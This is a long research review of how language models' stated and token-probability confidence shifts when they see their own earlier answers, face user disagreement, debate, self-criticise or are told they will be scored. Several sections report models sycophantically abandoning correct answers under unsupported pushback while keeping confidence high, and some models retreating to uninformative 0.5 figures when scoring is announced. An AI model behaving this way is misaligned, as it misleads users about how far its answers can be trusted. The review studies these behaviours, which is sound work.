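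### How one model can be both stubborn and easily shaken

The large negative scores point to a second bias, which is that the models overreact to disagreement. With the first answer hidden, disagreement moved Gemma 3 12B's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have on average, while agreement moved it 1.095 times as far. The ratios were 3.40 and 1.26 for Gemma 3 27B, and 2.44 and 1.08 for GPT-4o. In the earlier example of a model with 0.8 confidence and an adviser who is right 70% of the time, disagreement should lower confidence to 0.63. A fall 2.58 times as large would take it to 0.37, and the model would switch its answer.

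On a question with two options, a model should switch to an adviser's answer only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B switched more often than not when its confidence was below 0.77 and the adviser's accuracy was 50%. An adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss, so its disagreement should have had no effect. The threshold rose to 0.92 for an adviser with 60% accuracy and 0.96 for one with 70%.

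Some of the difference between the ratios for disagreement and agreement is arithmetic, because a confidence of 0.8 can fall much further than it can rise. Suppose the model in the example gave the advice twice its proper weight in both directions, multiplying or dividing the odds by the same factor twice instead of once. Agreement would then move its confidence 1.5 times as far as it should, and disagreement would move it 2.2 times as far. The gap in the experiment is wider than this, so arithmetic probably explains only part of it.

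It is also unclear how much the models were reacting to contradiction. When a model's first answer was hidden, nothing showed the model that the advice contradicted it, and the model may have given the advice too much weight because it was the only answer shown. However, when Gemma 3 12B's first answer was visible, disagreement still moved its confidence twice as far as it should have, after the researchers subtracted the boost from seeing that answer.

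The two biases together explain how the same model can be stubborn in one exchange and easily swayed in another. Seeing its earlier answer raises the model's confidence without justification, so it repeats that answer too confidently when nobody objects. Disagreement lowers its confidence too much, so the outcome after an objection depends on which bias is larger. In Gemma 3 27B the two opposite errors almost cancelled out, giving a score of 0.007 that could be mistaken for good judgment.

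GPT-4o changed only 0.7% of its visible answers when the other model gave no answer, but 83.8% when the other model disagreed. When there was disagreement, having its answer visible made GPT-4o only slightly less likely to change it, since it changed 87.9% of hidden answers.

The pattern also appeared on questions that weren't about latitudes. The researchers fitted a statistical model of these effects to Gemma 3 12B's answers to trivia questions, and it also predicted Gemma's confidence and changes of answer on school maths problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, changed 18.1% of its answers when they were visible and 42.6% when they were hidden, but the researchers could not measure its confidence because OpenAI does not expose its token probabilities. A small DeepSeek model did not follow the advice at all. The exact ratios may not carry over to current chatbots, because all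 of these models are well over a year old and an ordinary user's objection comes without a stated accuracy.

### Why a visible answer raises confidence

The model might simply copy the letter it gave before, without considering the question again. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by asking which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task easy enough for the model to get right every time, and then replacing its answer with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5% of these planted wrong answers, compared with 8.8% of its own visible answers, so it must have been processing the question again rather than merely copying. A model may still rely more on its earlier answer when a question is hard and the mistake is less obvious.

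Another possibility is that text in the conversation outweighs knowledge that the model has to recall from training. The researchers tested this by listing 400 invented cities and their latitudes in the prompt, so the model didn't need to recall them from training. The bias was about as strong as before. The model changed 17.2% of its answers when they were visible and 33.2% when they were hidden.

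The bias disappeared when the researchers told the model that the first answer came from another language model of similar size. It then changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a drive for self-consistency. A simpler explanation might be that the model learned the pattern from its training text, where people usually agree with what they have just said but often disagree with others. It would then favour an answer labelled as its own even without a drive to defend it.

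The similar bias in stated confidence mentioned earlier can be large. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, the six models' stated confidence was on average 18 percentage points higher when an answer was presented as their own than when the same answer came from the user. The difference ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for Qwen3 30B. The researchers assigned the answers, including wrong ones, so the increase often applied to options the models would not have chosen.

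Kim and Kang found a much smaller difference when they compared answers that models had actually produced. When a model got a question wrong, its stated confidence was only 4.4 points higher for its own wrong answer than for another model's wrong answer. They point out that this difference may have arisen because the answer fitted the model's existing beliefs, regardless of who had written it.

### Follow-up answers and debates

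Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, tested whether models become steadily more confident over a long conversation, as they might if their own words raise their confidence. The study asked three models a question and then four follow-ups, such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?" The stated confidence of Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell by 3.2 points between the first turn and the fifth. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant change.

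These results are weak evidence in either direction. Harshavardhan used only 15 questions per model in this condition, and the fall in Claude's confidence came almost entirely from five open-ended questions with no single correct answer. Confidence on factual questions did not change, but it was already close to 100%. One follow-up asked what the model was "most and least confident about", which could have prompted doubts.

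The paper also reports changes in expected calibration error (ECE), but these are hard to trust. As a control, Harshavardhan asked each question five times in separate conversations, where the order should make no difference. Gemini's ECE still fell from 0.327 the first time to 0.005 the second, which suggests a problem with the scoring.

Models become more confident when they have to argue for a position. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models argue assigned sides of policy questions over three rounds. After each speech, the models privately stated their chance of winning. The average rose from 72.9% to 83.3%, and in 61.7% of debates both sides finished at 75% or higher, so at least one side was overconfident. In another version, each model debated a copy of itself and was told that its chance of winning was exactly 50%. The average still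 rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

Models gave their final estimates after writing their closing speeches but before seeing their opponents'. This timing may have biased the estimates, although a well-calibrated debater would allow for it. The estimates also concern winning a debate rather than being right.

Arguing may raise a model's confidence in whichever answer it ends up with. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated causal reasoning questions and stated their confidence. A model's confidence did not fall when it successfully defended its answer, and it often rose considerably when the model switched to its opponent's. A tendency to protect the original answer would not produce that increase. Some of the increase may be justified, since agreement between two models is evidence that an answer is right.

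### Failing projects and changed attitudes

People also defend their decisions by putting more money into projects that are going badly, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, ran a classic test of this on o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The model acted as an executive who invests in one division of a company, learns that the division has done badly, and then splits another $20 million between it and a second division.

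In the original human experiment, people were most likely to escalate when they had made the first investment themselves. o4-mini gave the failing division slightly less in that situation, an average of $4.65 million compared with $5.18 million when a predecessor had made the first investment. When o4-mini had made the first investment, the prompt also warned that the executive's job depended on sound judgment.

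The same model gave 69% of a $50 million budget to a failing division when it played an executive who had championed that division for over 20 years. But the executive's stock options were tied to the division, so the character also had a financial reason to support it. Barkett and colleagues compared the result with an even split and did not run a version without these pressures.

In a further experiment, two agents discussed the investment. The paper reports that they escalated in 99.2% of cases when they were equals and 46.2% when one had the final say. However, its figures are inconsistent, because it gives average allocation shares of 0.992 and 0.462 for two groups of almost equal size but an overall average of 0.487.

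Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested whether gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, shows a sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already spent on it. Mentioning past spending makes people about 35 percentage points more likely to continue. With the model, it made no difference in nine of the twelve versions of the task and changed the likelihood by less than 2 points in the other three. The test was easy because the prompts stated that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping would be more cost-effective.

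In a more open-ended task, a record of failed searches did make most models perform worse. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave nine models a research question along with a record of either ten search steps that led nowhere or an equally long series of neutral searches. Eight of the nine models were less likely to find a more productive line of search after the failed steps than after the neutral ones. The drop was 5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 15 for Claude Opus 5 and 63.5 for Qwen3-Next.

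Describing the failed steps as the model's own work rather than a previous assistant's made no detectable difference. The models therefore seem to have followed the direction of the text in the prompt rather than favoring their own work. But in this comparison Xiao and Yu summarized the steps in the user's message under both descriptions, so the test might have missed a bias that depends on the model's own earlier turns being in the conversation.

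One experiment on attitudes looks more like human self-justification. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rate him, but told it not to base the ratings on the essay. The ratings still moved towards the essay's position, and they moved further when the prompt said GPT-4o was free to choose which side to take. Compared with an essay on an unrelated topic, a favourable essay raised the ratings by 2.75 standard deviations with this apparent choice and 2.01 without it.

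People's attitudes also shift more when they believe they chose freely to argue for a position. Models tend to continue in the tone of the preceding text, which could explain why the ratings moved but does not obviously explain why choice mattered. Controlling for another model's ratings of essay quality did not reduce the effect of choice, as it might have if the essays written under apparent choice were more persuasive. Lehr and colleagues leave open whether the mechanism resembles the human one. They measured attitudes, so the result does not show that writing an essay makes a model more confident in a factual answer.

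### Whether "bolstering" is the right word

In Tetlock's 1989 experiment, people bolstered a position only when they had committed to it and also expected to defend it. In the two-turn experiment, Gemma 3 12B committed to an answer but had no prospect of having to defend it. It answered with single letters and gave no reasons, yet its confidence still rose.

Debates are a closer match because the models have to produce arguments, but an audience made little difference there either. Average confidence rose by 10.7 points when Prasad and Nguyen showed the debaters each other's estimates, and by 11.1 points when the estimates were private.

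Kumaran provides some evidence of a mechanism in models themselves. Models answered questions, stated their confidence, and then chose whether to give each answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". In four non-reasoning models, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The median difference in AUROC was 0.20 for numerical confidence, but only 0.02 for token-probability confidence. Stated confidence showed the same pattern in four reasoning models.

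Kumaran altered Gemma 4 31B's internal activity along a direction associated with stated confidence, which changed how often the model withheld its answers. A model's stated confidence and whether it stands by an answer therefore seem to depend on a shared internal state. This could make its stated confidence resemble a person's defence of a position, even without any concern for reputation.

Training data may also explain some of the resemblance to people saving face. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often failed to correct errors in their own output, even when they could correct the same errors from an outside source. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5% across the models tested and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The paper links it to a shortage of training examples in which a writer notices and corrects a mistake. Adding a word such as "But" or "However" after the error helped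 models correct it, which a motive to save face would not easily explain.

Models do not always hold on to their starting beliefs. *Martingale Score* (2025) defines belief entrenchment as a systematic tendency to update towards what one already believes, whatever the evidence. A rational reasoner's current belief should not predict the direction of its next change, so researchers can test for entrenchment by checking whether it does. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applied this test to models searching for the best candidates in biochemical datasets, with another model estimating their beliefs from their written reasoning. It found no entrenchment, and the first round of data seemed to replace most of the models' prior beliefs.

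This evidence shows that models' behaviour resembles bolstering in people, but not that the two share a mechanism. A direct test would vary whether a model can see its first answer, tell it in half the cases that it will have to justify itself, and record its stated confidence and its reasons. If the theory of bolstering in people also applies to models, seeing the first answer should produce one-sided reasons mainly when the model has been told that it will have to justify itself. If the model has only learned to be consistent with its earlier text, that warning should make little difference.

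## Asking a model to criticise itself or warning it that it will be judged

People tend to look for objections to their own judgments when they learn in advance that they will have to justify them to an audience whose views they don't know. A developer can try to get the same behaviour from a model by prompting it to look for flaws in its answer or argue the other side. The prompt might instead say only that someone will review or score the answer, without asking the model to look for flaws. Researchers have measured how requests for self-criticism affect stated confidence, but they know much less about the effect of telling a model that its answer will be reviewed.

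### Looking for flaws after answering

In *CritiCal*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried a self-criticism prompt before turning to fine-tuning. A model answered a question and stated its confidence. They then showed it the question and its own response, told it to consider ambiguities, logical steps and anything it had overlooked, and asked for a new answer and confidence. The table gives the results for two small models before and after this step.

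| Model | Questions | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | One-step factual | 69.7 → 68.4 | 0.195 → 0.238 | 0.628 → 0.630 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Multi-step factual | 65.1 → 62.9 | 0.226 → 0.238 | 0.612 → 0.603 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Maths | 37.8 → 37.4 | 0.609 → 0.610 | 0.571 → 0.578 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | One-step factual | 52.4 → 52.3 | 0.326 → 0.327 | 0.598 → 0.602 |
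| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | Multi-step factual | 58.5 → 57.6 | 0.261 → 0.278 | 0.559 → 0.541 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | Maths | 65.1 → 65.1 | 0.480 → 0.516 | 0.274 → 0.271 |

Accuracy never improved, and calibration error rose in all six cases, though sometimes only very slightly. The DeepSeek model's AUROC of 0.27 on maths means it was usually more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, and self-criticism did not fix this.

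Zong and colleagues also ran five rounds of self-criticism with four models. On average, calibration got worse on factual questions and slightly better on maths. Llama became less confident over the rounds and Qwen became more confident, so the prompt seems to have amplified each model's tendency. The study had no condition in which models answered again without criticising themselves, so some of these changes may come from repetition or from seeing their earlier answers.

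A model can criticise itself in detail and still judge poorly. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) is a case study of six models on a single task. One model diagnosed its own error at length, but it was also the least accurate and most confident of the six in a blind version of the task.

One reason for these poor results may be that the critic can see the conclusion. In *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026), six agents in a simulated supply chain filed reports, and an auditor model tried to work out where a fault had entered. When none of the GPT-4.1 mini agents had named the right step, the auditor found it only 4.1% of the time. Deleting only the clause that named the agents' suspected step raised this to 45.2%, but lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7% in cases where the agents had named the right step. A model that reviews its own answer is in a similar position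 to this auditor, although Arslan did not test self-review.

### Arguing the other side and reflecting first

Telling models to consider the opposing case has had a clearer effect on confidence. In one version of their debates, Prasad and Nguyen told models to think about why their opponent could win as well as why they themselves would. Average stated confidence rose from 67.0% to 70.1% over the debate, compared with a rise of 10 or 11 points in most other versions. Two opponents' chances of winning should average 50%, however, so the models were still about 20 points overconfident.

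Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *REHEARSE*, tested a prompt that asks for reflection before the answer and one that asks for a check afterwards, both as comparisons for a method of their own. The early prompt told the model to list relevant facts, reflect on how certain it was, and then give its answer and confidence. The late one let the model answer and then asked whether the answer was correct and how confident it was. These are the averages for four models on three sets of questions:

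| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.641 |
| Facts and reflection first | 70.0% | 0.221 | 0.683 |
| Check afterwards | 63.4% | 0.218 | 0.668 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.692 |

Reflecting first reduced calibration error about as much as checking afterwards. Only reflecting first improved accuracy, as expected, since the check did not ask for a new answer. However, a plain instruction to think step by step did better than either, so the benefit of reflecting first may come from having room to reason rather than from looking for flaws. The results for individual models support this. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B gained a lot from reflecting first. For two models trained to reason before they answer, calibration error rose, from 0.101 to 0.106 for o3-mini and from 0.159 to 0.194 for gpt-oss-20B.

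These prompts differ in wording as well as timing. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, came closer to changing only the order. They asked four models who was at fault in 100 personal disputes from a Reddit forum, requesting either the verdict or the explanation first. Switching the order changed 22.8% of verdicts, while repeating the same prompt changed about 8%. Models blamed everyone or no one in 20.5% of verdicts when they explained first, compared with 15.2% when they gave the verdict first.

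This shows that the order can matter, but not which order is better, since the disputes have no correct answers and the models stated no confidence. Giving an explanation also differs from searching for objections. The order may have no special importance, since moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) also changed 22.5% of verdicts.

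### Announcing that answers will be scored

*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a model learns that a program will score it. The models played a game in which someone draws a chip from one of two urns, one mostly red and the other mostly blue. Another participant draws a chip from the same urn and reports its colour, and the model states how reliable it thinks this report is. A figure of 0.5 means the report carries no information. The reports were true 80% of the time, but the researchers did not tell the models this.

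Each game lasted up to twelve rounds with the same participant, under one of three sets of rules:

- The program did not score the model's figure.
- The program scored it, but never revealed whether the reports were true.
- The program scored it, and after each round showed the model the participant's chip.

For a stated reliability $\hat q$, the score in each round was

$$s = 1 - (\hat q - y)^2,$$

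where *y* is 1 if the report was true and 0 if it was false. This is one minus the Brier score for a single answer, so it too is a proper scoring rule.

Without scoring, GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller of the two OpenAI models tested, stated an average reliability of 0.81, which was almost exactly right. When told in the prompt that it would be scored without feedback, the model chose 0.5 in 97% to 100% of first rounds and kept to it, which made its judgments worse under that scoring rule. An answer of 0.5 scores 0.75 whether the report is true or false, while always answering 0.81 would score about 0.84 on average.

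With feedback, Luna's figure again started near 0.5 but climbed to 0.76 as the record of true and false reports grew. Arnold and colleagues found that the figure followed Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates reliability as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *k* true reports out of *n*. By the twelfth round the model had seen eleven reports, of which about 8.8 would be true on average, so the rule gives 9.8/13, or about 0.75.

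With feedback, Luna scored 0.808 per round over the whole game, which is better than 0.75 but below the 0.84 that a constant 0.81 would have earned. The model's unscored assumption of honesty happened to suit this participant, and the model almost never revised it during a game. Feedback would matter more with a less honest participant.

Other models reacted differently to scoring without feedback. Claude Sonnet 5 treated 73% to 97% of participants' reports as worthless, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so for 60% to 87%. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved, with a rate of 10% to 27% compared with 50% to 90% when unscored, and Claude Opus 5 hardly changed. In a pilot, a warning that hedging towards 0.5 would lose points moved one model's figure from 0.5 to 1.0, so Arnold and colleagues removed it from the prompt.

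The experiment mainly tested how models treat reports from people of different races. Luna discarded reports from people described as Black more often than those from people described as white, and a warning that reports "are not always accurate" widened the gap. The gap in stated reliability nearly disappeared with scoring and feedback.

These figures measure trust in someone else's report, so they do not show how announced scoring would affect a model's confidence in its own answers. If models reacted the same way, announced scoring would often push confidence towards a safe middle value. That would reduce overconfidence in some cases but weaken discrimination.

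Asking a model to account for its answer can also make the answer worse. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) gave models questions along with hints, such as what an expert or the majority supposedly thought. Explicitly telling the models to disclose what had influenced their answers cut accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7% and raised the share of answers swayed by the hint from 29.5% to 53.2%. The instruction may have drawn attention to the hints, much as accountable students in Tetlock and Boettger's experiment found meaning in irrelevant facts.

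Arslan told agents either that each was individually responsible for flagging faults or that they shared the responsibility. He expected shared responsibility to make them less likely to flag faults, especially in longer chains, but found no such pattern in GPT-4.1 mini or Claude Haiku 4.5. Every version of the prompt gave the agents some responsibility, so the experiment could not show the effect of accountability itself.

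### Showing a model its own record

In Fang and colleagues' method, the model gets feedback on its confidence. It first answers 50 four-option questions about common misconceptions, stating a confidence *c* each time. A right answer scores $\log_2(4c)$ and a wrong one $\log_2\big(4(1-c)/3\big)$, both multiplied by 30. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 55 points and a wrong one loses 87. At 99%, the figures are 60 and 187, so the extra confidence adds little to the reward for a right answer but more than doubles the penalty for a wrong one.

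The program then compiles a record of every round, including the answer, the confidence, the score and a running comment such as "You are currently overconfident." This record goes before each new test question, along with an instruction to adjust if confidence was too high or too low. The full method also includes an instruction to think step by step. Fang and colleagues tested the two parts separately, again averaging over four models and three sets of questions.

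| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.641 |
| Record only | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.288 | 0.658 |
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.176 | 0.692 |
| Both | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.166 | 0.677 |

The full method cut calibration error by 58%, but about four-fifths of the reduction came from step-by-step reasoning. The record reduced the error by another 0.036 and did not improve accuracy. It lowered AUROC in three out of four models that were already reasoning step by step. Feedback therefore seems to have corrected the models' overall confidence without making them better at recognizing which answers were wrong.

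The models may have responded to the comments on overconfidence more than to the scores. Replacing the scoring rule with one that awards or deducts *c* − 1/4 points barely changed calibration. This rule is not strictly proper, although Fang and colleagues say it is. If the chance of being right is *q*, the expected score is (2*q* − 1)(*c* − 1/4), which is highest at maximum confidence whenever *q* is above one half. A model trying to maximize its score should therefore have behaved very differently under the two rules. Records of 10 rounds also worked about as well as records of 50. A useful control would be to tell the model in one sentence that it tends to be overconfident, without showing it any record.

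REHEARSE resembles the feedback in the forecasting tournament described earlier, where people accountable for outcomes regularly saw their accuracy scores. It has no audience and does not require the model to justify anything.

### Questioning a model's reasons

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) tested how well models could defend their reasons. Nine models gave verdicts on 200 moral dilemmas. A judge model identified the type of argument used for each verdict and asked the standard critical questions for that type, such as whether another action would serve the same values. Two judge models then rated whether the answers were acceptable, relevant and sufficient to support the verdict.

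Most defences held up, but the judges found at least one failure in 18.2% of cases. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, accounted for about two-thirds of those cases. Under questioning, models usually qualified their claims rather than withdrawing them. They contradicted themselves or abandoned the original argument in only 2.1% of cases.

Models defended the reasoning that preceded a verdict slightly better than the justification they gave the user. This may be because a model could see both texts when defending its reasoning, so the difference may not show that self-criticism is stronger before a model commits to a verdict.

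The ratings are also a poor guide to calibration. Defences that hedged more scored lower, even though a good objection should make a model less sure. A model could score well by skilfully bolstering its position. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings cannot distinguish justified qualifications from unjustified ones, and they measured neither accuracy nor stated confidence.

### The missing experiment

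Experiments with models have reproduced some of the conditions that encourage self-criticism in people, but not together. Arnold and colleagues rewarded accuracy and announced the scoring before the models committed to their judgements, but the models were accountable to a program and were judging other people's reports. Henselmans and colleagues required a defence but did not tell the models in advance. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) cites Lerner and Tetlock and treats a model's stated reasons as its account of itself, but it varies the model's training and instructions, not whether the model was told it would be judged.

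Prasad and Nguyen came closest to testing a well-informed critic. They told models that their opponent was a highly skilled debater, when it was a copy of the same model. Stated confidence rose by 6.7 points over the debate, compared with 11.1 points when models were told they were facing a copy. The smaller rise need not reflect self-criticism, because facing a strong opponent is a good reason for lower confidence in winning.

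No published experiment appears to have measured a model's stated confidence after giving it early notice of review by an unknown audience interested in accuracy. Such an experiment would ask models factual questions and announce the review before the question, after it, or after the first answer. A model processes each token using only the text before it, so a notice after the question cannot affect how the model first processes the question. This difference in timing mirrors the one between early and late warnings in Tetlock and Kim's experiment.

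The notice would also vary in whether it reveals the reviewer's opinion and whether it describes the reviewer as caring about accuracy or about a particular answer. Control prompts would include an irrelevant notice of the same length and a plain request to answer again. If models respond as people do, early notice of a reviewer who cares about accuracy and whose views are unknown should improve accuracy or AUROC. A uniform drop in confidence would suggest that the model had only become more cautious in reporting its confidence.

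## What user disagreement does to stated confidence

Several studies have measured models' calibration before and after a user disputes an answer, or compared calibration when users agree with calibration when they disagree. Only some used the models' stated confidence. The rest computed confidence from token probabilities, and the two measures can give opposite results for the same conversation.

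### Calibration before and after an objection

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the turn-by-turn calibration error ECE@T, asked three small open models factual questions and told them to answer in a few words. They then replied with one of eight critical messages, chosen at random. One only expressed doubt ("Are you certain about that?"), one was insulting ("That is a stupid response!"), one said that most people would disagree, and one proposed a different answer. None of the eight offered evidence. The table shows the ECE of stated confidence before and after the objection.

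| Model | TriviaQA (trivia) | SciQ (science) | Natural Questions (web searches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 → 0.417 | 0.151 → 0.321 | 0.417 → 0.511 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.436 → 0.582 | 0.202 → 0.355 | 0.339 → 0.458 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.264 → 0.309 | 0.150 → 0.198 | 0.481 → 0.474 |

A single user objection nearly doubled Llama's calibration error on trivia and more than doubled it on science questions. Gemma's error changed much less. It fell slightly on Natural Questions, but Gemma was already so poorly calibrated there that its error had little room to grow.

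The likely reason is that the models gave up right answers without lowering their confidence to match. Zhang and colleagues tested this in Llama with sequence likelihood (the geometric mean of the token probabilities) rather than stated confidence. After the user objected, Llama changed far more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and likelihood was well above accuracy. In an average of 23.7% of the conversations where likelihood rose, Llama had swapped a right answer for a wrong one. Stated confidence may have followed the same pattern, but the paper does not give average stated confidence before and after the objection, so we don't know whether it was too high or too low.

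*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) also tested Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA and got the opposite result. After a message that called the model's answer wrong and named a plausible but wrong alternative, the ECE of its stated confidence fell from 0.497 to 0.375. This was not an improvement, because the gap between average confidence and accuracy grew slightly, from 0.31 to 0.34. The model was underconfident on average both times, stating 0.28 when it was right 59% of the time before the message and 0.10 when it was right 44% of the time afterward. ECE fell because the first answers included some overconfident groups as well as underconfident ones, while after the objection nearly all the error was underconfidence.

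The two studies differed in how they asked for confidence, worded the objections and graded answers. Any of these differences could explain why their results conflict, so neither result can be taken as the effect of pushback on this model's calibration.

Tran also gave the model different second messages after the same first answers, a comparison that Zhang and colleagues lacked. The model's stated confidence fell by 0.17 after the objection, but it also fell by 0.10 when the user said the answer was correct and asked for it again. More than half of the drop after the objection may therefore have been unrelated to disagreement. The extra turn alone does not explain the drop either, since the message "Again, briefly" lowered stated confidence by only 0.01. Other models behaved differently. The stated confidence of Microsoft's Phi-4 rose after all four of the main messages, including the objection.

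Qwen2.5 7B's answers scattered most when the user objected without offering an alternative. After "I think that's wrong", the model abandoned 71 of its 119 right answers and corrected 12 of its 81 wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 59.5% to 30%. Its stated confidence fell by only 0.16. Because its confidence had started well below its accuracy, the larger drop in accuracy roughly halved the gap between them.

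Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024) were the first to study this question, in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*. They tested four open models, adding a suggestion such as "I think the answer is x" to each question. In one task, the models predicted how unfinished conversations would end. When every suggestion was wrong, the models' accuracy fell by 21 to 45 percentage points, but the Brier score of their stated confidence improved by 0.076.

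The improvement came after recalibration. Sicilia and colleagues fitted a curve that converts a model's raw confidence into a probability, and refitted it for each mix of right and wrong suggestions. If users are always wrong and the model usually follows them, the model is predictably wrong, and the curve can assign low probabilities to its answers. Forecasting 60% for a model that is right 60% of the time gives a Brier score of 0.24, while forecasting 20% for one that is right 20% of the time gives a better score of 0.16. Someone reading the model's raw confidence in a conversation sees it without this correction.

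### When the user denies a true claim

*AssertBench* (Lee and Chowdhary, 2025) measured stated confidence using a single user message, before the model had taken a position. It presented each of 2,000 true claims from a fact-checking dataset in three ways. The user said "I know that this statement is factually correct", said the same with "incorrect" in place of "correct", or claimed not to know. The model agreed or disagreed and gave a probability, from 0 to 100, that its answer was accurate.

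The calibration measure was a root-mean-square error, which resembles ECE but gives more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. All seven models had their lowest error when the user affirmed the claim and their highest when the user denied it. The difference was about 15 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and about 68 for OpenAI's o3-mini. The Anthropic models generally varied much less than the OpenAI models.

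These differences mostly reflect changes in the models' answers. Suppose a model always agrees with the user and always states 85% confidence. When the user affirms a true claim, the model is always right and its calibration error is 15 points. When the user denies a true claim, the model is always wrong and the error is 85 points, even though its stated confidence is the same. Something similar probably happened with o3-mini, whose accuracy rose by more than 35% with an affirming user and fell by nearly 30% with a denying one. A user would still be badly misled, because the stated confidence didn't fall when the answers got worse.

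Because every claim was true, the test also favours models that tend to call statements true. Such a model would agree with the affirming user, contradict the denying one and look very resistant to pressure. This tendency might have helped Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was more accurate with both the affirming and denying users than with the neutral one. Lee and Chowdhary suggest instead that a user's opinion prompted the model to reconsider. Testing false claims would help distinguish the two explanations.

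Confidence in the neutral version helped predict which answers would change, but mainly for o3-mini. That model's confidence averaged about 89% on claims where it later kept the same verdict with both users and 71% on claims where it did not. The difference was only about 3 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o mini showed the reverse pattern, averaging 71% on claims where it kept its verdict and 76% on claims where it did not.

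### Token probabilities under persuasion

Two larger studies of persuasion measured only token probabilities. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) introduced DuET-PD, a test in which a user argues with a model over three turns. Nine models answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and safety. The user argued for a wrong answer if the model's first answer was right, and for the right answer if it was wrong. After each message, the researchers asked the question again and recorded the probability of the letter the model chose. They did not keep this check in the conversation.

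The first message changed accuracy and confidence more than later ones did. After three misleading messages, GPT-4o's accuracy on academic questions fell from 55.9% to 27.3%, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 37.4% to 1.3%. Llama accepted 98.7% of corrections and gave up 96.7% of its right answers under misleading messages, so its final answers were about as reliable as the user, regardless of the confidence it stated. GPT-4o was more selective, accepting 85.3% of corrections and giving up 51.1% of its right answers.

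The quality of the argument made little difference with the smaller models. When the user repeated a wrong answer without giving reasons, the seven open models gave up 76% of their right answers on average, and none of the six types of argument raised that rate. Arguments citing evidence raised the rate for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from 32% to 41%, so bare assertion still accounted for most of the effect.

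*PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) tested 22 models on 1,302 multiple-choice questions, asking each question once neutrally and once followed by a supposed expert's confident claim that a particular wrong option was correct. It measured how the claim shifted probability between the options. No version attributed the claim to an ordinary speaker, so the test cannot show whether the expertise mattered. For GPT-4, released in 2023, the average probability of the right option fell by 0.51 and that of the claimed option rose by 0.69. GPT-4 was also more confident in the wrong answers it gave after the claim (94.8%) than it had been in its right answers (86.9%). For GPT-4.1, the two shifts were only 0.01 and 0.02.

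The shifts are hard to compare across all 22 models because Celebi and colleagues scaled each model's probabilities differently. To reduce overconfidence, they divided each model's log-probabilities by a factor between 1 and 5. A larger factor flattens the probabilities and shrinks any change in them. GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 had similar factors, 2 and 2.5, so the contrast between them is probably real. Probabilities were unavailable for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, two of the most resistant models.

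### Asking for confidence can weaken an answer

Psychologists have found that people hold an attitude more firmly after expressing it repeatedly. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) tested whether models would resist persuasion better if they had to state their confidence, from 0 to 5, with each answer. Six models answered yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medical research and whether a post was hateful. They were then shown up to four rounds of false arguments written by GPT-4o. After each round, the researchers checked separately whether the model's answer had changed.

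On average across several persuasion tactics, asking models for their confidence made them less resistant in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and question set. The table gives the resistance scores for three of the models when the researchers used arguments with no added tactics. A higher score means fewer right answers turned wrong within four rounds.

| Model | General knowledge | Medical research | Hateful posts |
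|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 84.0 → 82.9 | 42.9 → 43.3 | 88.2 → 62.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.9 → 52.9 | 28.8 → 25.1 | 61.1 → 4.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.3 → 7.0 | 1.5 → 4.5 | 4.7 → 19.1 |

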